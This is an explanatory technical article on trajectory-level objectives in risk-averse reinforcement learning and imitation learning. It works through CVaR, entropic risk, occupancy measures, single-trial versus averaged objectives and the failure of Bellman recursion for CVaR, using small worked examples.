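# Trajectory-level objectives in risk-averse reinforcement learning and imitation learning

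## Trajectories, returns and per-step rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment that reacts to it. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward, and the standard aim is to maximize the sum of these rewards on average. In imitation learning, the agent instead learns to behave like an expert from recordings of the expert's behavior, often without receiving any reward.

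An expected sum of per-step rewards misses some of what people want from an agent. An investor may care mostly about the worst tenth of outcomes. An engineer who trains a car on a human driver's trips may want every trip to resemble one of the driver's, which is a stronger demand than matching the driver's habits on average. Such goals call for a *trajectory-level objective*, a score that depends on whole runs, or on the distribution of runs, and is not an expected sum of per-step rewards. Standard methods rely on the expected sum because it can be computed from average visit frequencies and because it lets the agent plan backwards from the last step without regard to the past.

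### Runs and returns

The usual model of the environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a distribution over starting states. The transitions are "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which may involve randomness. A Markovian policy uses only the current state and, in tasks with a fixed number of steps, the step number. A history-dependent, or non-Markovian, policy may use everything that has happened so far in the run.

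One run of a policy produces a trajectory, or history: the full sequence of states and actions $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H)$, where $H$ is the number of steps. The return is the sum of the rewards along it,

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h).$$

In tasks with no fixed end, later rewards usually count for less so that the sum of rewards stays finite. The reward $t$ steps after the start is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The return varies between runs of the same policy because the environment, and often the policy itself, is random. The return distribution gives the probability of each possible return.

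Standard reinforcement learning uses only the mean of that distribution. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example of what this leaves out. One policy reliably earns 5, and another earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. Their means are 5 and 5.5, so an agent that maximises expected return chooses the second policy, although many people would prefer the first.

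### Expected return as an inner product

Let $d_h(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. Averaging $d_h(s,a)$ over the $H$ steps gives the occupancy measure $d(s,a)$, the expected fraction of steps at which the policy visits that state-action pair. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) call it the policy's statistical "footprint" in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*.

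The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, however strongly the steps depend on one another. So the expected return $J$ is

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h} r(s_h,a_h)\Big] = \sum_{h}\sum_{s,a} d_h(s,a)\, r(s,a) = H \,(r \cdot d),$$

where $r \cdot d$ is the inner product: multiply each pair's reward by its frequency and add up. If the reward changes with the step, the same argument gives $\sum_h r_h \cdot d_h$, the form that appears in *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024). In the discounted case the occupancy measure weights early visits more heavily and a factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $H$, but nothing else changes.

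The vector $r$ describes the task and $d$ describes the policy, so two policies with the same occupancy at every step have the same expected return under every per-step reward. If expected return is the goal, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, one can ignore the recursive structure of the problem and maximise a linear function over the occupancies that the dynamics allow.

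A single run has visit frequencies too. The empirical occupancy of a trajectory is the share of its steps that the run spent on each pair,

$$\hat d_\tau(s,a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbf{1}[s_h = s,\, a_h = a],$$

and it is random, because the trajectory is. Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate this with a robot that should spread its time evenly over three rooms, where the passage to the third room may wreck it. A cautious policy shuttles between the two safe rooms and gets practically the same frequencies every time. A bold one sometimes covers all three rooms and sometimes gets stuck for good, and its occupancy measure is a blend of lucky and unlucky runs.

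The average of $\hat d_\tau$ over runs is $d$. When the score is linear in the frequencies, scoring each run and then averaging gives the same result as scoring the average, since $\mathbb{E}[r \cdot \hat d_\tau] = r \cdot d$. The two results generally differ for a nonlinear score. Neither occupancy records the order of events, and Zhu and colleagues call the single-run version a "bag of states".

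### The Bellman recursion

The sum's other use is in planning. Let $V_h(s)$ be the expected reward still to come from state $s$ at step $h$. It splits into the reward for the current step and the value of wherever the agent lands next:

$$V_h(s) = \sum_a \pi_h(a \mid s)\Big[r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}(s')\Big], \qquad V_{H+1} = 0.$$

Here $\pi_h(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. This equation is the Bellman recursion, which starts at the last step, after which there are no more rewards, and works backwards. Replacing the average over actions with the maximum finds the best policy instead of evaluating a given one. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) set out both versions in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*.

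With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, there are up to about $10^{32}$ different trajectories, but the recursion needs only about 8,000 multiplications by transition probabilities.

The Bellman recursion works for expected return because past reward does not affect which action is best. If the agent has already collected $g$, its expected total is $g$ plus the expected reward to come, and $g$ is the same whichever action it takes now. Under other objectives, the best action can depend on $g$. Suppose an agent has one move left and can take either 1 for certain or a coin flip between 0 and 3. The coin flip adds more expected reward, 1.5 rather than 1, regardless of $g$. But if the objective is to maximize the probability of finishing with at least 3, an agent that already has 2 should take the certain 1, while an agent that has nothing should gamble. Skalse and Abate give this dependence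 on past reward as the intuition for why risk-averse goals are hard to translate into per-step rewards. Of the three risk measures that follow, only the entropic one has a Bellman-type recursion.

### Measuring risk and difference

A risk measure turns a return distribution into a single number that reflects more than the mean. In all the formulas here, higher values are better. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the return is at most $x$.

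Value at risk, or VaR, at level $\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the return, the smallest value that the return fails to exceed with probability at least $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(G) = \inf\{x : F(x) \ge \alpha\}.$$

VaR marks the edge of the bad tail and ignores how bad things get inside it. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages over that tail. It is the mean return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, and Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, write it as an average of quantiles:

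$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the worst possible return. Some papers, such as *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022), instead use the expected return given that the return is at or below the VaR. The two formulas agree when the return has a continuous distribution, but they can differ when the return has a nonzero probability of exactly equaling the VaR, which is common in small examples.

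The entropic risk measure has no cut-off. It weights every outcome, and bad ones exponentially more:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(G) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta G}\big], \qquad \beta > 0.$$

(Santos and colleagues state it for costs, without the minus signs.) As $\beta$ goes to zero, it approaches the mean, and a larger $\beta$ means more risk aversion. For a normally distributed return with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it equals $\mu - \beta\sigma^2/2$.

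In the choice between a certain return of 5 and an even chance of 11 or 0, CVaR at level 0.5 is 5 for the safe policy and 0 for the gamble. Under the entropic measure, the safe policy is still worth 5, but the gamble's value depends on $\beta$. The gamble is preferred at $\beta = 0.01$, where it is worth 5.35, and the safe policy is preferred at $\beta = 0.1$, where the gamble is worth 4.06.

Imitation needs a way to measure how far one distribution is from another. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $p$ from $q$ is

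$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

It is zero only when the two are identical, and infinite if $p$ puts any probability where $q$ has none. It also depends on which distribution comes first. KL compares probabilities value by value and takes no account of how close the values are, so a certain return of 5 is infinitely far from a certain return of 5.1. The Wasserstein distance does take account of it. For two return distributions with quantile functions $F_1^{-1}$ and $F_2^{-1}$, it is the average gap between their quantiles,

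$$W(F_1,F_2) = \int_0^1 \big|F_1^{-1}(u) - F_2^{-1}(u)\big|\,du,$$

and here it comes to 0.1.

### Two coin flips

An MDP with one state, two steps and two actions is enough to show the limits of what per-step rewards can express. Action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and action $b$ gives 0, with no discounting. Three policies choose actions by flipping a fair coin. X flips at each step. Y flips only at the first step and repeats the same action at the second. Z also flips only at the first step, but takes the opposite action at the second.

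At either step, each of the three plays $a$ with probability 1/2. Their occupancy measures are therefore identical at each step, and each has mean return 1, but their runs are quite different.

| Policy | Equally likely runs | Return 0 | Return 1 | Return 2 | Mean return | CVaR at level 0.5 | Average KL from (1/2, 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | aa, ab, ba, bb | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
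| Y | aa, bb | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Z | ab, ba | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The worst half of X's outcomes consists of the quarter with return 0 and another quarter with return 1, so its CVaR is 0.5. (The conditional-expectation formula gives 2/3 because it includes every run with return 1 and so averages over three quarters of the outcomes.) The CVaR is 0 for Y, whose worst half is all zeros, and 1 for Z, whose runs all return 1. The entropic measure at $\beta = 1$ gives the same order, with values of 1 for Z, 0.76 for X and 0.57 for Y. The Wasserstein distance from X is 0.5 to both Y and Z, and the distance between Y and Z is 1.

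The last column scores imitation of a hypothetical expert who mixes the two actions evenly within every run. Each run's score is the KL divergence of its action frequencies from (1/2, 1/2), so a run of *aa* or *bb* scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and a mixed run scores 0. Y's runs always score $\ln 2$, Z's always score 0, and X's get each score half the time. Pooling the runs before scoring gives all three a score of 0.

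Risk and imitation happen to rank the three policies the same way here, but they measure different things. If both actions gave a reward of 1/2, every run would return exactly 1, so any risk measure of the return would be the same for all three policies, but the KL column would not change.

No per-step reward can separate them either. Let the reward be anything at all, and let it change between the steps. The expected total is then

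$$\tfrac12\big[r_1(a) + r_1(b) + r_2(a) + r_2(b)\big]$$

for X, for Y and for Z. Adding the returns of *aa* and *bb* uses the same four numbers as adding those of *ab* and *ba*, so Y cannot come out ahead of Z, or behind it.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found the same obstruction in a slightly different setting. One of their tasks has two states and requires the agent to take a different one of two actions in each. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal. In another task, the agent must always move in the same direction in a grid world, and no per-step reward ranks the four policies that do this above all others. The problem also appeared when they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no matching reward.

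Applying a concave utility function to the per-step rewards, as economists do with money to model caution, does not reproduce risk aversion over the return. Skalse and Abate prove that if two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other. So no reward function has a return that equals an exponential, logarithmic or quadratic utility of the original return.

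### What memory has to do with it

X is Markovian, but Y and Z need memory because the agent's second action depends on its first. The state is always the same, so it does not record the first action.

Memory makes the ambiguity possible. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) shows that two policies that each apply a fixed rule to the current state have the same occupancy measure exactly when they have the same distribution over trajectories. For policies with memory, the same distribution over trajectories still implies the same occupancy measure, but the reverse can fail. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) proves that every history-dependent policy has a Markovian counterpart with the same occupancy measure, and hence the same expected return,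 under a mild condition that always holds with discounting. The two policies can still produce different trajectories. In the paper's example, one action continues the run and the other ends it. A policy that continues exactly three times and then stops always produces runs of four actions. Without discounting, its Markovian counterpart continues with probability 3/4 at each step, so its runs also average four actions but can have any length from one action upwards. If the step number is part of the state, X is the Markovian counterpart of both Y and Z.

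A policy can sometimes use the step number instead of memory. For example, a policy that always plays $a$ first and $b$ second has the same return distribution as Z and the same even split of actions in every run. However, its occupancy at each step differs from Z's, so a reward given only for $a$ at the first step distinguishes the two. Even if a Markovian policy uses different action probabilities at the two steps, its return distribution is always at least 0.41 from Y's in Wasserstein distance. It gets that close only by playing $a$ with probability 0.71 at both steps, or 0.29 at both.

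The other solution is to add the missing memory to the state. Skalse and Abate note that their result can fail in a tree-shaped environment, where each state determines the path that led to it. If the state in the coin example included the first action, a reward of 1 for switching at the second step would give X, Y and Z expected scores of 0.5, 0 and 1, which match the CVaR column. The match does not extend beyond these three policies, since always playing $a$ has the best possible CVaR, 2, but scores 0 under the switching reward.

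## Deciding whether the score applies to each trajectory or to their average

The three coin-flip policies received different scores when each run was scored separately, but the same score when their frequencies were pooled across runs first. A nonlinear objective therefore has to specify whether to average before or after scoring. Published formulas are often ambiguous about this because $d$ can stand for either the frequencies in one run or their average across runs.

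### Three places to put the average

Let $F$ turn a vector of visit frequencies into a score, with higher scores better, and let $\rho$ be a risk measure such as CVaR. There are three ways to combine them with the randomness of the runs:

$$F(\mathbb{E}[\hat d_\tau]) = F(d), \qquad \mathbb{E}[F(\hat d_\tau)], \qquad \rho\big(F(\hat d_\tau)\big).$$

$F(d)$ is the infinite-trials objective. As the number of runs grows, their pooled frequencies approach $d$, so $F(d)$ is the score of infinitely many runs pooled together. The single-trial objective $\mathbb{E}[F(\hat d_\tau)]$ is the average of the scores of individual runs. The risk objective $\rho(F(\hat d_\tau))$ also uses individual scores, but gives bad runs more weight than an average does.

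For the robot with three rooms, $F(d)$ may favor the bold policy because its lucky and unlucky runs can cover the rooms evenly when averaged together. The single-trial objective scores each run separately, then averages the good coverage scores with the bad ones. The CVaR of the coverage score at a low level averages only the worst scores, which come from the runs where the robot got stuck.

Most work on nonlinear objectives uses $F(d)$. Researchers call the problem convex reinforcement learning when $F$ is concave (or convex, for costs), and a general-utility MDP when $F$ can be any function. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, give three common choices of $F$ as costs. Written as objectives to maximize, they are the entropy $-\sum d \ln d$ for exploration, $-\lVert d - d_E\rVert_2^2$ for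 imitating an expert with occupancy $d_E$, and $\min_k r_k \cdot d$ for an agent that must do well under whichever of several reward functions an adversary picks.

$F(d)$ is appealing partly because it is easier to optimize. The dynamics impose only linear constraints on $d$, so if $F$ is concave, every local maximum over the possible occupancies is also a global maximum. At least one optimal policy is always Markovian, although it may have to be randomized.

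The formulas for $F$ do not settle which objective someone wants. Each goal has a version of all three:

| Goal | $F(d)$ | $\mathbb{E}[F(\hat d_\tau)]$ | $\rho(F(\hat d_\tau))$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The runs match the expert when pooled | Single runs are close to the expert on average | Even bad runs stay close to the expert |
| Exploration | The runs cover the states evenly between them | Single runs cover the states evenly on average | Even bad runs cover most of the states |
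| Return | A function of the mean return | Expected utility of the return, or the chance of reaching a target | VaR or CVaR of the return, or its mean minus its variance |

The entropic risk measure fits both categories. It is a risk measure of the return, but because the logarithm is increasing, maximizing it is the same as maximizing $\mathbb{E}[-e^{-\beta G}]$, the average of a score computed for each trajectory.

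Mutti and colleagues (2022) list $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[r \cdot d]$ among the choices of $F$. But for a fixed $d$, $r \cdot d$ is a single number, and the CVaR of a constant is that constant. Read literally, the entry is just $r \cdot d$, so both $F(d)$ and $\mathbb{E}[F(\hat d_\tau)]$ would give the ordinary expected return, with no aversion to risk. The entry makes sense only as the CVaR of $r \cdot \hat d_\tau$ over runs, which is a risk objective with a linear $F$. *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2023) adds $r \cdot d - \mathrm{Var}[r \cdot d]$ to the list, and this entry has the same problem.

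Both papers also include linearly constrained problems, such as maximizing reward within a budget, among those where averaging first does no harm. Their proof applies the budget to the average cost. An agent can meet that budget by overspending in half its runs and underspending in the rest, so requiring every run to stay within a limit is a different problem.

### The same choice with several rewards

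Multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which each step yields several rewards, has the same distinction under other names. Let $\mathbf{G}$ be the vector of returns, one for each reward, and let $u$ be a utility function that turns this vector into one number. The scalarised expected return is $u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}])$, and the expected scalarised return is $\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$.

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each criterion. A company that processes large numbers of videos every day cares about its average power use, throughput and latency, so $u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}])$ suits it. A patient undergoes a treatment only once, so the utility of the average outcome is irrelevant to them and $\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$ is the better criterion.

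The scalarised expected return is a special case of the infinite-trials objective above, and the expected scalarised return is a special case of the single-trial one. This is because each component of $\mathbf{G}$ is $H$ times an inner product $r_i \cdot \hat d_\tau$, so $u(\mathbf{G})$ is a function of one run's frequencies.

Mertens and colleagues also simulated a monthly work schedule. Three employees with different skills share three tasks that expose them to different doses of a toxin, and an employee's utility drops steeply once their total dose for the month passes about 400. The policy trained on $\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$ rotated the staff and kept all three totals near 400. The policy trained on $u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}])$ protected the two more experienced employees and left the third with a much higher dose. The experiment used only three random seeds and a different learning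 algorithm for each criterion, so part of the difference may come from the algorithms.

Mertens and colleagues recount a proof by Subramani and colleagues that scalarised expected returns, $u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}])$, can express every ranking of policies that expected scalarised returns can, given the right rewards and the right $u$. The proof covers only policies that apply one fixed rule to the current state, and the result fails once policies can have memory. The three coin-flip policies have the same expected return vector for every choice of rewards, so no $u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}])$ can tell them apart.

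### The Jensen gap

Suppose a policy produces frequencies $d_1$ with probability $p$ and $d_2$ otherwise. The graph of a concave function lies on or above the straight line between any two of its points, so

$$F\big(p\,d_1 + (1-p)\,d_2\big) \;\ge\; p\,F(d_1) + (1-p)\,F(d_2).$$

Jensen's inequality extends this to any distribution of runs. Since the average of $\hat d_\tau$ is $d$,

$$F(d) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[F(\hat d_\tau)].$$

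For a concave $F$, the infinite-trials score is never lower than the average score of single runs. The two are equal if $F$ is linear or if every run has the same frequencies. If $F$ is strictly concave and the frequencies vary between runs, the infinite-trials score is higher.

For squared distance, the gap is the variance of the frequencies:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat d_\tau - d_E \rVert_2^2 \;=\; \lVert d - d_E \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \sum_{s,a} \mathrm{Var}\big[\hat d_\tau(s,a)\big].$$

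For the entropy, and for the negative KL divergence from an expert, the score of the average occupancy exceeds the average score of the runs by $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(\hat d_\tau \,\|\, d)]$, the average divergence of a run's occupancy $\hat d_\tau$ from the policy's own occupancy $d$. This gap is $\ln 2$ for the policy that flips one coin and then repeats its action. Imitating an expert in every run therefore requires matching the expert on average and varying little from run to run.

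The finite-trials objective of Mutti and colleagues covers the cases between one run and infinitely many by pooling the frequencies of $n$ runs before scoring them. If the runs are independent, pooling divides both the variance and the squared-distance gap by $n$.

### How much a policy can lose

Jensen's inequality compares two scores of the same policy. A practitioner who has trained a policy on $F(d)$ has a different worry, namely how far it falls short of the best policy for the number of runs that will actually take place. Mutti and colleagues give an upper bound on this loss. They assume that $F$ changes by at most $L$ times the sum of the absolute changes in the frequencies. With $S$ states, $H$ steps per run and $n$ pooled runs, they state that the loss is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

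$$4LH\sqrt{\frac{2S\,\ln(4H/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For three states, six steps, one run, $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 146. The absolute differences between two frequency vectors add up to at most 2, so with $L = 1$ two scores can differ by at most 2, and the bound is uninformative for a single run. It does give a convergence rate, since quadrupling the number of runs halves it, but it falls below 2 only at about 5,300 runs.

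Some of the excess is avoidable, because the steps of the published proof give a factor of $2L$ in front of the square root, not $4LH$. This lowers the figure to 12, which is still six times the largest possible loss. The assumption on $F$ is also restrictive. No finite $L$ covers the entropy everywhere, because the entropy becomes infinitely steep as a frequency approaches zero.

For a concave $F$, Jensen's inequality leads to a more useful bound. Write $J_\infty$ for the infinite-trials score of a policy and $J_1$ for its single-trial score. Let $\pi_\infty$ be the best policy for $J_\infty$ and $\pi_1$ the best for $J_1$. Then

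$$J_1(\pi_1) \;\le\; J_\infty(\pi_1) \;\le\; J_\infty(\pi_\infty),$$

and subtracting $J_1(\pi_\infty)$ from both ends shows that the loss is at most $J_\infty(\pi_\infty) - J_1(\pi_\infty)$. This is the Jensen gap of the policy that the practitioner already has. To estimate it, one can run the policy many times in a simulator, score the pooled frequencies, and subtract the average of the separate scores. If the result is small, training for single runs has little to offer.

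### Three small experiments

Mutti and colleagues compared the two kinds of policy in three tiny environments, with 1,000 runs for each result.

The exploration task has three states and six steps, and the score is the entropy of the state visits. The policy optimized for single runs visited every state twice in every run, which gives the maximum entropy, $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The policy optimized for $F(d)$ randomized in all three states, and some of its runs visited the states unevenly.

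A simple chain shows how large such a loss can be. The agent starts in a middle state and must move to one of two end states, where it can stay or go back. If it flips a fair coin for each choice, it visits all three states equally often in the long run. But of the 32 equally likely six-step runs, only 2 visit each state twice, and 16 miss one of the ends. The average entropy of a run is 0.83, while the state frequencies pooled across all the runs have an entropy of 1.09.

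The better policy in this chain improves on the other by not choosing actions at random, and it does not need to remember the past. The agent's own choices are the only source of randomness in the chain, so a fixed schedule of actions, one for each step number, produces the even run every time.

The imitation task has two states and 12 steps, and the expert spends a third of the time in one state and two thirds in the other. The single-run policy matched these proportions exactly in every run, giving a KL divergence of zero, while the $F(d)$ policy matched them only in some runs. Chance alone makes such mismatches likely, because an agent that enters the first state with probability 1/3 at every step has the right frequencies on average but makes exactly four visits in only 24% of runs. Its average KL divergence is 0.044.

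The risk task lasts five steps and uses CVaR at level 0.4. The agent can pursue a state that gives a reward of 10 but may send it to a state that gives none, or settle for a safer state that gives a reward of 1. Mutti and colleagues report that a history-dependent policy, which can react to how the run has gone so far, did significantly better than the Markovian policy optimized for $F(d)$. This is the weakest of the three results because the method they used to find the single-run policy gives the agent a reward of $F(\hat d_\tau)$ at the end of each run, and CVaR over runs does not assign a score to any one run.

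They chose the simplest environments they could, so the experiments establish that the gap exists and leave open how often it matters in practice.

### Longer runs do not always help

A long run has more time to even out, and Mutti and colleagues (2023) suggested that the difference between one run and many disappears when runs never end. In *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) found that this depends on how one counts the visits and on the environment.

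The gap can remain with discounting. In their example, an agent leaves its starting state for one of two others and stays there forever. Suppose it picks each destination half the time, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $F(d) = -\sum_s d(s)^2$, which rewards even visits. Averaged over runs, the occupancy measure is $(0.1, 0.45, 0.45)$, which scores $-0.415$. Each run puts the remaining 0.9 on one destination, so it scores $-0.82$. Even if the agent could move back and forth, a longer run would not fully close the gap, because the first ten steps always carry 65% of the weight.

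Santos and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the gap. If $F$ curves downward at least as strongly as $-\tfrac{c}{2}\lVert d\rVert_2^2$, then for $n$ pooled runs of a policy with one fixed rule

$$F(d) - \mathbb{E}[F(\hat d_n)] \;\ge\; \frac{c}{2n}\sum_{s,a}\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat d_\tau(s,a)\big],$$

where $\hat d_n$ is the pooled frequency vector. For squared distance $c$ is 2, and the bound equals the gap exactly.

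If every step has equal weight and runs go on forever, whether a gap remains depends on where runs can end up. In a *unichain* environment, any deterministic policy that always applies the same rule to the current state eventually leads to one set of states, which the agent keeps revisiting wherever it started. Every infinitely long run of a fixed-rule policy then has the same frequencies, and the gap disappears for any bounded, continuous $F$. A *multichain* environment can trap different runs in different sets of states. This happens to the agent with two destinations, whose undiscounted scores are $-0.5$ for the average and $-1$ for each run.

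The unichain result does not extend to policies with memory. In a unichain environment with one state and two actions, an agent could flip a coin at the start and repeat the chosen action forever. Each run would then contain only one of the two actions, while the average over runs would be an even split between them.

In simulations, Santos and colleagues gave the agent a small chance of jumping to any state at each step, which made all their environments unichain. The gap disappeared as the discount factor approached 1, but persisted with stronger discounting. Real runs are finite, however, so if the agent rarely leaves a set of states, a run must be long enough to include many exits before its visit frequencies settle.

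### Rankings that no per-step reward can produce

A single-trial objective gives every trajectory a score, so it ranks trajectories. Abel and colleagues proved that for some rankings, no per-step reward produces returns that rank the trajectories the same way. In their example, an agent passes through two states and chooses action $a$ or $b$ in each, and the ranking puts *ab* and *ba* above *aa* and *bb*. As in the coin example, the returns of *ab* and *ba* have the same sum as those of *aa* and *bb*, whatever the rewards and the discount factor, so *ab* and *ba* cannot both have higher returns than *aa* and *bb*. A single-trial objective can express this ranking, for instance by scoring each run on how evenly it divides its steps between the two actions.

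Many other rankings have a matching reward, and Abel and colleagues give a way to check. Requiring one trajectory to rank above another imposes a linear inequality on the unknown rewards, so a linear program can either find suitable rewards or show that none exist. This takes time polynomial in the size of the input, which includes the list of comparisons. That list would be enormous for a complete ranking of long trajectories.

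Passing this test is also not enough when outcomes are random. The agent then has to weigh how much better one trajectory is than another, and a reward can rank trajectories correctly but get the differences between them wrong. Suppose three trajectories have scores of 0, 5 and 6, and a reward gives them returns of 0, 5 and 11. The ranking is the same, but an even chance of the best or the worst trajectory averages 5.5 under the returns and 3 under the scores, so it beats a guaranteed middle trajectory only under the returns.

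Adding the first action to the state would remove the obstacle here too, because *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes the limit as applying to rewards that are Markov with respect to the same state space.

Single-trial objectives cannot express some goals about how trajectories are distributed. Suppose a delivery company wants half its vans on each of two equally long roads. If one road scores 3 and the other 5, a policy that picks each with equal probability scores 4 on average, which is worse than always taking the second road. If both roads score the same, every mixture gets that score too. No score for single trips can therefore make the even split the unique best choice, but a concave $F(d)$ can.

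### How many runs, and who bears each outcome?

If $F$ is linear and there is no risk measure, applying $F$ before or after averaging gives the same result. Otherwise, the choice depends on how many times the policy will run and on who bears the outcome of each run.

$F(d)$ is the right objective when the policy will run many times and only the combined result matters. This applies to the delivery company if it wants to limit traffic on each road. It also applies to a team mapping an area with many drones, since a gap left by one drone does no harm if another fills it.

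For a small fleet, it is better to score the frequencies pooled over the actual number of runs. This can change the kind of policy that works best. For a single run, a deterministic policy with memory is always good enough. But in an example by Mutti and colleagues, where several agents explore a branching environment without communicating, the best policy chooses randomly between branches, because agents following the same deterministic route would all visit the same places.

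A large number of runs is not enough to justify $F(d)$. A hospital may use the same treatment policy for thousands of patients, but a good result for one does not make up for a bad result for another. Each patient's outcome needs its own score, which points to $\mathbb{E}[F(\hat d_\tau)]$. The same goes for an investor who will live through only one market history, however many the simulator can generate. The per-trajectory objective is harder to optimize. In their paper on online planning, Santos and colleagues proved that the best policy may have to depend on the history as well as the current state and step number.

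Averaging the patients' scores still allows large benefits for some to outweigh serious harm to others. If that is unacceptable, the hospital should apply a risk measure to the scores. With CVaR at level 0.1, for example, it would choose the policy that maximizes the average score of the worst-scoring tenth of patients.

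## Checking whether a risk measure can be optimised one step at a time

The simplest way to find the policy that maximises CVaR would be to use the Bellman recursion with CVaR in place of the mean. This works only if the reward already collected never changes which continuation is best, as is the case for the mean.

### A two-step gamble

Step one gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At step two, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 1 and a risky option that gives 0 or 3 with equal probability. The state at step two does not depend on the first reward. The table lists the four deterministic policies and the entropic risk measure (ERM) of each at two values of β.

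| After 0 | After 2 | Total return | Mean | CVaR at level 0.5 | ERM, β = 1 | ERM, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 1 or 3, equally likely | 2 | 1 | 1.57 | 1.95 |
| risky | risky | 0, 2, 3 or 5, equally likely | 2.5 | 1 | 1.21 | 2.34 |
| risky | safe | 0 (1/4), 3 (3/4) | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2.16 |
| safe | risky | 1 (1/2), 2 (1/4), 5 (1/4) | 2.25 | 1 | 1.52 | 2.12 |

Gambling after 0 and playing safe after 2 gives a CVaR of 1.5, which is higher than under any other policy. Playing safe after 2 gives half of all runs a total of 3. Gambling after 0 gives another quarter of runs a total of 3 and leaves the remaining quarter at 0. The worst half of outcomes is therefore a quarter at 0 and a quarter at 3, which average 1.5.

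A policy that ignores the first reward cannot match this, even by randomizing. Suppose it gambles with probability $q$ in both cases. Totals of 0, 1 and 2 then have probabilities $q/4$, $(1-q)/2$ and $q/4$, which add up to exactly one half. These totals are therefore the worst half of outcomes, and their average is

$$2\Big[0\cdot\frac{q}{4} + 1\cdot\frac{1-q}{2} + 2\cdot\frac{q}{4}\Big] = 1$$

for every $q$.

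The recursion with CVaR finds one of these inferior policies. At step two, the safe option has a CVaR of 1 and the risky one has a CVaR of 0, so the recursion selects the safe option. Recording the first reward in the state does not help by itself, because the safe option still has the higher CVaR in both cases. The values are 1 and 0 after a first reward of 0, and 3 and 2 after a first reward of 2. The recursion fails because it evaluates each branch separately, whereas the objective pools runs from both branches.

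The branch that did not happen can even reverse the right choice. If step one pays −2 or 0 instead, every total drops by 2, and the best policy gambles after −2 and plays safe after 0. So an agent with 0 in hand and one step left should gamble if it could have had 2, and play safe if it could have had −2. (An agent that tracks its running total against a suitable budget can find the best policy step by step.)

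### Two conditions

*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe et al.) gives two conditions that an objective must meet for the recursion to be exact. Both start from two return distributions, one of which scores at least as high as the other.

- **Translation:** adding the same constant to every outcome of both distributions does not reverse their order.
- **Independence:** mixing both with the same third distribution, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order.

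The translation condition lets an agent ignore the reward it has already collected, and the independence condition lets it ignore the branches it did not reach. CVaR meets the translation condition, since adding $c$ to every outcome adds $c$ to the CVaR. It fails independence, which requires that mixing two options equally with the same third option does not change their ranking. For example, when CVaR is the mean of the worst 50% of outcomes, a certain 1 has a CVaR of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 3 has a CVaR of 0. After each is mixed equally with a certain 3, the CVaRs are 1 and 1.5, so the ranking reverses.

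The probability of finishing with a total reward of at least 3 meets the independence condition, since it is an average of a score for each run, but it fails the translation condition because the best last move depends on the reward already collected.

### Why exponential utility passes

Let $g$ be the reward collected so far and $X$ the random reward still to come. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-e^{-\beta(g+X)}\big] = e^{-\beta g}\;\mathbb{E}\big[-e^{-\beta X}\big].$$

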